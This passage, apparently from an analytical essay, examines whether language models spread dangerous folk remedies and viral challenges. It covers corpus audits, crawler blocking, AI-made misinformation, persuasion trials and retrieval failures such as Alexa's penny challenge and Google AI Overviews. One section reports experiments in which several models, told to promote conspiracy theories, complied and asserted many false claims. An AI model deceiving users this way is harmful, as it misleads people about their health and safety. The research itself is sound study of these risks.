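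C4 was estimated to contain only one document supporting the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Yet Flan T5, which was trained on C4, gave a technical-sounding explanation when asked how vaccines contain them. The model is unlikely to have learned this from endorsements in its training data, and more likely to have followed the premise of the question.

### How far twelve claims can take the argument

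Only six of the twelve claims are about treatments, and the two that no model denied don't represent dangerous folk remedies well. Fluoridated water isn't a remedy, and the main risk of magnet therapy is that someone might use it instead of effective care. MMS is the most poisonous product in the set, but most web text about MMS and autism opposes it, with support ratios of 6% in Dolma and 5% in RedPajama.

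C4 is the exception, with a ratio of 58% for MMS, but that reflects only about eight supporting documents. C4 is also the oldest of the three corpora. News organisations published investigations of the bleach in 2019, so the newer corpora may contain warnings that C4 lacks. If so, a burst of press coverage can shift a corpus against a dangerous remedy.

Gerson therapy is a more worrying case, because a cancer patient who relied on it could lose the chance of effective treatment. In every corpus, about half of the documents that took a side endorsed it, and its ratio in RedPajama, 57%, was slightly higher than those for fluoride and magnets. Yet Jia and colleagues do not list it among the claims that no model denied, which suggests that a high ratio does not always produce a bad answer.

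The ratios are uncertain. If 60 of the sampled documents took a side, a ratio of 31% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. The estimated counts are even less certain, because each is the product of several such figures. GPT-4o did the labelling, and the study does not report any check of its labels for these claims against human judgement. A single author classified the models' answers. The researchers also found many low-quality and duplicated documents, which can inflate the counts.

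A keyword search misses pages in other languages and testimonials that refer to a product only by a nickname. Filtering may also have changed the mix of pages before anyone searched. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, which found that cleaning had disproportionately removed some kinds of content, including some health material.

The study's most serious problem is that it shows only a correlation. Claims that sound more plausible, or that have a longer history of serious research, would probably attract more sympathetic pages, and a model might also be slower to deny them for other reasons, including how its developers trained it to answer. Even the results for abbreviations were no stronger when the researchers compared a model with its own corpus than with someone else's, because the corpora contain much of the same text. Experiments in which researchers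 plant misinformation in a corpus avoid this problem.

The open-corpus models are also small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since changed the data and the later training. The study is good evidence that endorsements of false cures are common in training text, but much weaker evidence about how a model released in late 2026 would answer.

Larger audits of web training data are now practical. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, note that one earlier search for harmful content covered 1% of the files in a Common Crawl release, and another covered a million pages. They built a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, taken from the training data for a Swiss model. Each search took less than two seconds, and the system could handle long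 lists of misinformation terms. With such an index, researchers could count pages about hundreds of remedies, including powders such as greta and azarcon.

Someone would still have to decide what each page recommends, because a count of pages about a remedy is little help in predicting whether a model will learn to recommend it. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched three French-language web collections for medical text. They kept less than 10% of each, and what they kept still mixed scientific papers and clinical guidelines with wellness blogs and commercial pages. They point out that a scientific review and a promotional post about the same supplement can receive the same topic label.

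### Which sites shut crawlers out

Commercial health sites, blogs and news outlets publish most of the endorsements. The ratio of endorsements to rebuttals in future training data will depend partly on whether these sites or the ones that rebut them allow crawlers.

A website can use a public file called robots.txt to list the crawlers it wants to exclude, but crawlers can ignore it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Differences in popularity did not fully explain the gap between the two groups.

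The figures for Common Crawl matter most for open corpora, because so many are derived from it. In May 2025, 48% of the reputable sites blocked its crawler, compared with 3% of the misinformation sites.

A server can also refuse to send a page when it recognises a crawler's name, which a robots.txt file doesn't show. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by sending requests under the name of ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers. About a quarter of sites refused, among both reputable and misinformation sites. Under the name of another Anthropic crawler, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused. The misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files suggest, although the reputable sites still blocked more overall.

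The study did not examine training data. It was designed to compare news sites, so it offers little evidence about the health departments and poison centres that write many of the warnings about dangerous remedies. News articles were among the main sources endorsing the twelve claims, so blocking news sites also excludes some endorsements.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, examined what happens to a corpus when developers respect websites' bans on AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every document from sites that barred any AI crawler on a set list as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. The medical sites that had opted out included WebMD, Healthline, Medical News Today and the JAMA Network, which publishes medical journals. Nine such sites accounted for about 10 billion tokens,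 ten times as many as ten major news sites. The mix of topics changed little, but the share of news articles fell and the share of personal blogs rose.

Fan and colleagues then trained small models, with 1.5 billion parameters, on each version of the corpus. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge, averaging 42.5% with the full corpus and 42.8% with the reduced one. The model trained on the reduced corpus did worse on questions containing facts altered to mislead it. The researchers suggest that newspaper articles help models resist such falsehoods.

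They also trained a model on the reduced corpus and added the blocked medical sites near the end of training. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, this raised its score from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test that includes public-health claims. After 100 billion tokens, the same addition raised the score by only 0.6 points. These effects are small and come from very small models. Still, the experiment changed only the training text, so it is better evidence of cause than a correlation across twelve claims.

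Some developers have already removed such text from the training data of working models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes an open model whose developers applied sites' current blocks to older crawls as well. English lost more text than the other languages did. Other developers keep pages that Common Crawl copied before a site blocked it. Their data still includes old rebuttals of well-known remedies but lacks what reputable publishers have written since. Blocking could therefore do the most harm when a challenge is new or a cure is newly fashionable.

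Small websites rarely opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. A blog that praises a home cure will therefore usually remain available to crawlers. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl and omitted sites that block its crawler. In Slovakia, the list missed about a third of the opt-outs for this reason.

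Online shops are sometimes an exception. Lawenda found that about three quarters of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs were defaults that platforms had set for their customers. The platforms in the study include providers of ready-made online shops, so a company selling a bogus remedy could have opted out of AI training without knowing it.

Blocking is unlikely to explain the ratios that Jia and colleagues found. C4 predates the AI crawlers being blocked, and the other two corpora draw largely on pages from before blocking grew rapidly. If blocking has an effect, it will be on newer models.

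### Remedy text written by AI

The support ratio depends only on the number of endorsements per refutation, so doubling the endorsements has the same effect as losing half the refutations. For vaccines and autism in Dolma, either change would raise the ratio from 31% to about 47%. Generative AI has made it very easy to produce more endorsements.

The company Originality.ai ran its AI-detection software on text from 558 herbal-remedy paperbacks published in the first nine months of 2025 and judged 82% of them to be at least partly machine-written (*82% of Amazon “Herbal Remedies” Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written*, 2025). One had topped Amazon's herbal category for much of the summer, although its supposed author and the experts who praised it do not appear to exist. Nineteen titles referred to a herbalist who had promoted plant remedies for cancer and AIDS.

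Originality.ai sells detection software, so it has an interest in finding machine-written books. It scanned sample pages, descriptions and author biographies, and left out books rated below four stars. Its exact percentage may well be wrong, but the growth in publishing can be measured without a detector. FlowingData (2026) summarises a New York Times report on two business school professors who gathered data on 10 million Amazon books. The number of e-books published each month rose from around 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025, and the professors found that nonfiction was the most affected. Amazon disputed the size of the increase but would not release its own figures.

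Many of the herbal books recommend familiar, mostly mild plants such as chamomile, ginger and mint. The larger danger is that the books often ignore side effects and may encourage readers to use herbs in place of medicine. A model trained on them might learn to describe a remedy pleasantly and omit its dangers. Some machine-written books pose a more immediate risk. 404 Media reported that AI-generated foraging guides were on sale on Amazon, and the New York Mycological Society warned that a poor description could lead someone to eat a deadly mushroom.

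Health misinformation on video has also grown quickly. In July 2026 Maldita.es' *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026) identified 1,046 YouTube channels that used AI to spread health misinformation, almost all of them fronted by an invented doctor. More than three quarters of the channels had appeared since January 2025. Together they had published more than 96,000 videos in 33 languages, with about 1.84 billion views. The preview image for one video carried a promise that cancer would disappear within a day, but the video covered everyday habits for preventing cancer. Some channels made money from subscriptions, donations or health guides. In September Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) described 232 Facebook accounts that shared supposed health advice and had 81.5 million followers in total.

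Those investigations counted the accounts they found, so they don't measure what share of health videos comes from AI. Two smaller studies looked at popular videos. Kim (2026), in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?*, reports a South Korean public health agency's figures on the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos about older people's health posted in April 2026. Forty-two used AI, and 24 of those impersonated doctors or other experts. Only six videos featured a real expert. After a member of parliament raised the issue, Google reviewed 51 channels and closed ten. The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* reports a similar share on TikTok, where the marketing agency Hallam found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos.

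None of these studies traced the material into a training corpus. A crawler can copy a book's description and sample pages, but a video adds little unless someone collects its transcript. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues warn of a possible loop in which crawlers gather machine-written falsehoods from open sites, models learn from them, and people use those models to write more. Such a loop is plausible for folk remedies, but its size is unknown.

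Removing duplicates from training data may make the problem worse. It reduces a widely reprinted warning to a single copy, but if a seller has a model write forty differently worded articles praising the same tea, most of them may remain.

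## The case that models hold dangerous practices back

The audit by Jia and colleagues, which best supports the first view, also contains evidence for the opposite one. In Dolma, documents opposing a claim outnumbered those supporting it for nine of the twelve claims studied, and the general models mostly denied the claims when asked directly.

On the second view, we should expect this, because the web that carries the sales pages also carries medical research, fact-checks and notices from poison centres, and post-training teaches a model to rely on them for questions about health or injury. A model can also respond to a particular person's reasons, which a leaflet can't. Suppose a mother writes that an orange powder cured her baby's upset stomach. A leaflet can tell her that such powders often contain lead, but a model can add that stomach upsets usually pass without treatment, that a baby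 with lead in the blood may look well, and that a blood test would show whether hers has any. If she replies that her grandmother gave the powder to all her children, the model can respond to that too.

Whether models hold dangerous practices back depends on how well post-training covers these practices and on whether people change their minds when a model disagrees with them.

### How post-training produces a warning

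Developers start with written rules, and OpenAI publishes its own in the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every rule and instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that most of the rules are defaults, which users and companies building products on the model can override within limits that OpenAI sets. A tea company could therefore probably make its shopping assistant cheerful about herbs, but it is less clear whether leaving out a warning about liver damage would break OpenAI's limits.

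The rules have no effect until post-training builds them into the model, through example answers that follow them and comparisons of better and worse answers. Graders, who may be people or other models, make the comparisons. A common method trains a scoring model on them, so that

probability that graders prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers. If an answer that warns about brindleroot scores two points more than one that leaves the danger out, the formula gives an 88% chance that graders would prefer the warning. These scores then guide reinforcement learning. The scoring model has learned from a great many comparisons, so it can score an answer about a remedy that no grader ever saw. It also picks up the graders' weaknesses. If they tend to prefer agreeable answers, training will make the model more agreeable.

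Models learn to refuse through the same process, when graders prefer declining to helping. Many developers also add classifiers, separate programs that screen messages and can block a reply or change how the system handles it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, and a router that sends conversations showing acute distress to models that reason before they answer.

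### OpenAI's rules on dangerous challenges

By October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "dangerous challenges for minors". That December, the company added principles to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists dangerous activities and substances among the subjects that need extra care. Under these principles, the model should offer safer alternatives, encourage teenagers to talk to someone they trust offline and, if the danger is imminent, urge them to contact emergency services. OpenAI was also introducing software to estimate users' ages, and said it would apply the under-18 settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age.

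In March 2026 OpenAI released six policies for other developers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A developer gives a policy to a classifier as a prompt, and the classifier checks messages against it. One policy covers "dangerous activities and challenges". OpenAI calls the set a starting point and says its internal rules go further. In July, OpenAI wrote in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that ChatGPT has stronger safeguards on "risky viral challenges" and other subjects for anyone it estimates to be under 18.

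These rules suit dangerous challenges much better than folk remedies. None of the three announcements about teenagers mentions home cures. Most of the people in the Oregon ivermectin cases were over 60, and a parent asking about a powder for a baby is also an adult, so the teen rules would not apply to them. The phrase "dangerous activities and substances" might cover an overdose of allergy tablets, but few people would take it to include a herbal tea.

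OpenAI presents the under-18 principles as intended behaviour, and its announcements don't report how often ChatGPT follows them when a teenager asks about a stunt. Independent tests for young users are also scarce. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers meant to catch risky exchanges between young people and chatbots. Fifteen volunteers aged 13 to 21 shared 344 of their conversations. The researchers split these into 3,999 short exchanges, labelled them by hand and judged 918 unsafe. Adding synthetic conversations brought the total number of exchanges to 12,449.

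The researchers scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of alarms that are correct, and recall (*R*), the share of risky exchanges that the classifier catches. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so a classifier scores well only if both are high. Existing classifiers scored between 0.09 (OpenAI's moderation tool) and 0.73 (Aegis). The researchers' own model scored 0.88, but they had trained it on the same kind of data, and the other tools had been built for different definitions of risk.

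The test offers little evidence about dangerous challenges. Its six main areas of risk include mental wellbeing, toxic language and privacy, but none is specific to stunts, and the researchers did not grade the safety of the chatbots' answers. The results do show a general difficulty with screening. The best model had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.89. If half of the test exchanges were risky, it wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a service where only one exchange in a hundred was risky, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. A developer who wants to avoid blocking ordinary homework questions therefore has a reason to make a classifier less sensitive, which would make it miss more dangerous exchanges.

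### Conversations that change beliefs

There is better evidence that people listen when a model contradicts them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults, who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. When GPT-4 argued against the theory, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. When GPT-5.2 did so, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked to the model about an unrelated subject. In the GPT-5.2 group, 23.1% of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of those who had discussed an unrelated subject.

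The researchers also changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked. The effect was about as large when participants knew in advance that the model would try to persuade them, when the model was instructed to inform rather than persuade, and when its replies were half as long. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, nearly as much as a whole conversation. But when the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The experiments were too small to detect modest differences between the other versions, but the effect clearly depended mainly on facts.

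Even among participants who reported the most agreement from family and friends, belief fell by 7.3 points more with GPT-5.2 than in the comparison group. This is relevant to remedies that pass between relatives. Participants gave all of these ratings immediately after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the change lasted.

When a challenge or a cure is new, few facts about it may be available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in a similar situation, run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were 472 and 1,042 Americans who held conspiracy theories about the events. A conversation with a model left their belief about 7 points lower than an unrelated conversation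 did, and about 6 points lower than reading a fixed list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on factual argument than in conversations about older theories and more on pointing out how much was still uncertain. A model could likewise explain that nobody has checked whether a new stunt is safe.

The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a different shooting, although general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations build no lasting skill at recognising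 falsehoods. Someone a model has talked out of brindleroot tea may therefore be just as ready to believe in another false remedy.

### Chatbots against leaflets

A 2026 review, *Generative AI and health misinformation*, concludes that AI rebuttals can reduce false health beliefs under some conditions, particularly when they are conversational and based on evidence. Several of the larger recent health trials were about changing parents' minds on the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. They measured willingness to accept an effective vaccine, which is related to rejecting a bogus remedy but not the same.

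In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of four groups. One group received nothing, another read their government's information on the vaccine, and the other two talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes, one with the model in its usual style and one with it in a chattier style. The researchers gave the model each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. They measured effects in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of the answers. Compared with receiving nothing, the usual chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 and the chattier one by 0.33, but the government information raised it by 0.53.

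After 45 days, neither chatbot group was more willing to vaccinate than the group that received nothing, while people who read the government information were still modestly more willing. None of the groups reported more vaccinations. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test".

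A larger trial from October 2025 also found no clear advantage for the model. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* compared a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, a government brochure and an unrelated conversation among 7,368 Americans, some of whom did not yet have children. Relative to the unrelated conversation, the vaccine conversation raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points out of 100 and daughters by 7.7, while the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5. Neither difference between the vaccine conversation and the brochure was statistically significant, although the conversation produced more very large changes. Another AI model checked 15,559 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated only 0.4% of them medically inaccurate, which is good evidence that a model can stay accurate when it is instructed to support the medical consensus.

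*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result, from a trial of 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in China in the first half of 2024. All the parents in a school class received either a purpose-built chatbot or the usual local vaccine promotion. After two weeks, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine. Nearly half of the chatbot group had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others. The chatbot group also became slightly better at identifying rumours, from 2.5 correct out of 4 to 2.7.

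Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate did not rise in either group, so the chatbot may have helped mainly by answering practical questions about age, price and booking. Hou and colleagues did not compare the chatbot with a good leaflet. Still, it sent more people to a professional, which is what one would want from a model asked about a folk remedy.

In all of these trials, researchers instructed a model to correct a belief or encourage vaccination. A chatbot that someone opens at home has no such instruction, and the person may want help with a remedy rather than an argument about it. The results also apply better to remedies than to challenges, since a teenager who tries a challenge to win friends' approval may hold no false belief to correct. A model might do better to question whether the friends would approve, but none of the trials tested that.

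### Refusing without explaining

A refusal avoids giving dangerous advice but leaves the question unanswered. A teenager who gets no answer about a stunt can look for the video, and a parent can search for the remedy and land on a seller's page. Professor Fernández-Pichel, who has compared language models with search engines on health questions, said in Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* that the models often gave more focused answers than search engines, whose results were cluttered. About 10–15% of the models' answers were inaccurate, which the professor considered too many for medical information. Whether a refusal makes someone safer depends on where that person goes next, which the belief trials did not measure.

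When GPT-4 had to argue without evidence in *Just the Facts*, it still told people that their theory was false, but they mostly went on believing it. This suggests that disapproval alone won't achieve much. A warning that black salve destroys healthy skin while the cancer keeps growing should therefore work better than just saying that the model can't recommend it.

With stunts, however, warnings might spread the idea. That is a good reason for a model not to bring up a challenge unprompted, but a weaker reason to refuse a teenager who asks about one by name and so has already heard of it. A model can explain the danger without explaining how to do the stunt, and OpenAI's under-18 principles partly support this approach by calling for safer alternatives.

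### Persuasion in the wrong direction

A model that can talk people out of a false belief may be able to talk them into one. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o changed belief by similar amounts, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against.

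The damage was reversible, at least in the short run. After a model corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and barely reduced GPT-4o's ability to debunk. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often argued against it instead.

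Some of the remaining effect came from true statements that the model had selected to mislead. Similarly, an answer about a plant used as a folk remedy could accurately describe how long people have used it and how popular it is, and still leave the reader more confident in it.

The last experiment compared four newer models with their usual safeguards, again under instructions to promote the theory and with permission to invent evidence.

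| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | Claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, while the other three models mostly obeyed. These results have little bearing on ordinary questions, since hardly anyone tells a chatbot to deceive them. They are more relevant to a seller who sets up a chatbot to promote a bogus cure. If the models treat such cures as they treated conspiracy theories, three of the four would probably comply.

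Participants in the experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share willing to post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while none of the four models raised that share by more than 9 points when told to promote it. Folk remedies spread when people recommend them to each other, so a model that makes its users less likely to pass on a claim could also protect people who never use it. However, the posts were not real, and people may be less careful about what they tell a sister or a neighbour.

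### Whether newer models are safer

Defenders of current models also argue that unfavourable audits describe models that developers have since replaced. This objection can be made to Jia and colleagues' study, and GPT-5.2's behaviour partly supports it, because ordinary GPT-4o had attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations under similar instructions. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were also among the most advanced models available when the researchers tested them, so a recent release date does not guarantee safe behaviour.

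Other signs of progress are harder to interpret. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell further with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4, but the two experiments had different participants and slightly different procedures. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were following the Model Spec better than before, but it did the measuring itself, against its own rules, which did not yet include the under-18 principles.

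A better test would put the same questions to successive models from one developer and have the same people grade the answers. The method Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) used in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* would suit this well. They took vaccine myths listed by Germany's public health institute and put each one to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, posing both as a curious sceptic and as a convinced believer. Two medical experts graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. The study can't show a trend because it included only one model from each company. The researchers also work for the vaccine maker Pfizer. Independent researchers could repeat the study with each new release and add folk remedies and challenges. *Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?*, a 2025 evaluation that found ChatGPT's answers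 mostly accurate, also calls for constant retesting.

The reply that the tested models are outdated applies equally to the favourable results. The trial with 7,368 Americans used GPT-4 Turbo when it was nearly two years old, and a later model might be more accurate or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Old models also stay in use. Anyone can still download the open models that Jia and colleagues tested, and a company that built a health chatbot on one of them may never have updated it.

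## The case that retrieved pages and the wording of questions are to blame

On the third view, many failures come from the pages a search returns and the assumptions in the user's question. The training text may have been good on the subject. A chatbot that searches the web can change its answers overnight, even if its developer never updates it.

In a typical retrieval system, software turns the question into a search, splits the pages it finds into passages, and ranks them. One common method converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and compares them:

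similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is close to 1 when two texts are about the same thing. It depends much less on which side a text takes, so a page that recommends brindleroot tea and a page that warns against it could both score highly. The system adds the few highest-scoring passages to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Developers train models to stay close to these passages because this usually makes answers more accurate, but it makes them worse when a passage is false or has lost its context.

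### A warning read out as a suggestion

In December 2021 Kristin Livdahl and her ten-year-old daughter were copying physical challenges from a PE teacher on YouTube when the girl asked Amazon's Alexa for another. Alexa said it had found something on the web, named the website and described the penny challenge, a stunt with a coin and a live socket. Livdahl shouted "No, Alexa, no!" and her daughter did not try it. The BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* lists electric shocks and fires among the dangers, and quotes a fire officer who warned that people can lose fingers, hands or arms.

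Alexa had taken the words from an article on the website Our Community Now. According to The Jerusalem Post, the site confirmed this and said it had published the article in January 2020 to warn parents. The headline was also a warning to parents. Arab News compared Alexa's answer with the original and found that Alexa had stopped after the sentence describing the stunt. It left out the next sentence, which mentioned internet fame, and the bracketed warning that followed, "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!"

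The article seems to have later disappeared from the site, according to Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug*, but several outlets had already quoted the same wording.

Amazon did not say why Alexa chose this page. Her.ie (2021) suggests that the algorithm matched the word "challenge", which is plausible. The girl meant a game, but the article used the word for a stunt that was injuring teenagers. An excerpt that included the warning would have been better, but still a strange answer to a child who wanted something to do.

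Amazon's help account first asked Livdahl to send details through a link. The company wrote to her directly two days after her post and then announced that it had fixed the error. It seems to have blocked such requests entirely, since 92.9 WBUF, a radio station in Buffalo, reported that Alexa no longer suggested anything when users asked for a challenge. For *Amazon Alexa Told a 10-Year-Old Girl to Play With a Live Wall*, a Gizmodo reporter asked Google's assistant for a challenge and got harmless thought exercises, such as inventing a national holiday, which looked like stock replies. Blocking a request or answering it from a fixed list works for party games, but it would not work for the wide variety of questions that people ask about their health.

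The case also shows a weakness in counting endorsements. Anyone labelling documents as Jia and colleagues did would have marked this article as opposing the penny challenge. But a warning usually describes the stunt, and that description may be the passage that best fits a request for a challenge. A system that retrieves excerpts could therefore suggest a stunt even if its corpus contained only warnings about it, with a support ratio of zero. This makes it less reassuring if dangerous challenges appear online mostly in warnings.

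Alexa had made a similar mistake before. In November 2020, according to the Jerusalem Post, the British MP Andrew Percy complained that Alexa answered questions about Jews with misleading selective quotations. In one answer, Alexa attributed an antisemitic conspiracy claim to the website of Palestinian Media Watch, a group that collects such statements to expose them.

Still, the penny challenge was a single incident in 2021, nobody was hurt, and Alexa was reading an excerpt aloud. A current language model given the whole article would very probably detect the warning. The risk remains for systems that pass on only fragments of a page, but one incident doesn't show how often such failures happen now.

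### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, model-written summaries above its search results, to users across the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd ones. One recommended adding glue to pizza, an idea from an old Reddit joke, and another recommended eating rocks, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

Liz Reid, who ran Google Search, explained the second answer in a blog post that month. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so there were few serious pages on the subject, a situation Google calls a data void. A geology software company had reposted the Onion article, and the summary was based on that copy. The wording of the question made things worse because it implied that people should eat some rocks.

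A new folk remedy can be in much the same position. Until doctors have heard of it, a search may find little except sellers' pages, and the people most likely to search for it are those who have just been told that it works.

Google responded by limiting its use of satire and forum posts and tightening the conditions for showing summaries on health questions. Reid also said that fewer than one in seven million searches with an AI Overview had produced content that broke Google's policies. That figure is hard to use here because an answer can be wrong about a medicine without breaking them.

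In January 2026, The Guardian reported more serious errors. It found that AI Overviews had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food, even though these patients often struggle to eat enough to withstand treatment. The newspaper also found summaries that gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Storyboard18 notes that people with abnormal results could wrongly conclude that they were healthy.

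Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the summaries linked to reputable sources. It then removed the summaries for particular questions about liver tests. A spokesperson would not discuss individual removals but said that Google acts when a summary lacks context or breaches its policies. Slightly rewording the questions still brought the summaries back, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Removing answers one question at a time works poorly because people can word the same question in hundreds of ways.

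If Google was right about the sources, the fault lay in the summary. A hospital can publish a table of normal values and explain below it why a doctor should interpret them. A summary that includes only the table repeats Alexa's mistake.

Other evidence suggests that models often make statements that the pages they cite don't support. Southern, in Search Engine Journal, points to SourceCheckup, a method for checking whether the sources cited in a medical answer support what it says. Wu and colleagues, who developed it, reported in 2025 that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in the cited sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study that found the same fault in AI Overviews. An unsupported statement may still be true, because the model may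 have learned it correctly in training, but links to reputable sites don't show that an answer came from them.

These errors are also hard to check afterwards. Southern notes that the same search can produce different summaries at different times, so an auditor who wants to find the cause has to save the answer and the pages it drew on immediately.

Google says AI Overviews tell people when they should seek expert advice. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that no disclaimer appeared when users first saw medical advice, and that the disclaimer that eventually appeared was below the summary in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this.

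In July 2026 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media gave its lowest rating, "unacceptable risk", to two Google search features, AI Overviews and the conversational AI Mode. The group ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15, Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports. Both features failed all five of the group's tests for severe harm. Many children can't easily avoid them, since Google is often the default search engine on school devices and users can't turn the AI answers off.

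Google rejected the findings, objecting that the searches were ambiguous, contrived and unlike real ones (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). It also said it could not reproduce many of the answers, and complained that the report criticised Search even when Search had returned only links.

The objection that the searches were contrived matters more for estimating how often children see a bad answer than for judging whether the safeguards work, because a child who uses an odd or ambiguous phrase needs them too, as the girl who asked for a "challenge" did. Google's failure to reproduce the answers proves little if the summaries change from one search to the next. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) discloses that the institute behind the review takes money from industry, including some makers of the products it rates, and says the institute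 keeps full editorial control.

The same programme rated Gemini, Google's chatbot, "high risk" with its teen protections on, one level better than Google's search features. Google makes both, so the gap may reflect how it built each product more than what its models learned. But the rating covers many kinds of harm and does not measure how either product handles stunts or home cures.

### An invented disease

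A Swedish experiment, described in Nature in April 2026, gives the clearest evidence that a chatbot can pick up a false medical claim within weeks. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. Two blog posts about it appeared on 15 March 2024, and by 13 April Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing bixonimania as a real condition.

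Two fake research papers followed in late April and early May as preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. They contained many clues that they were fake, including a statement that the whole paper was made up and an acknowledgement thanking someone at Starfleet Academy, an institution from *Star Trek*.

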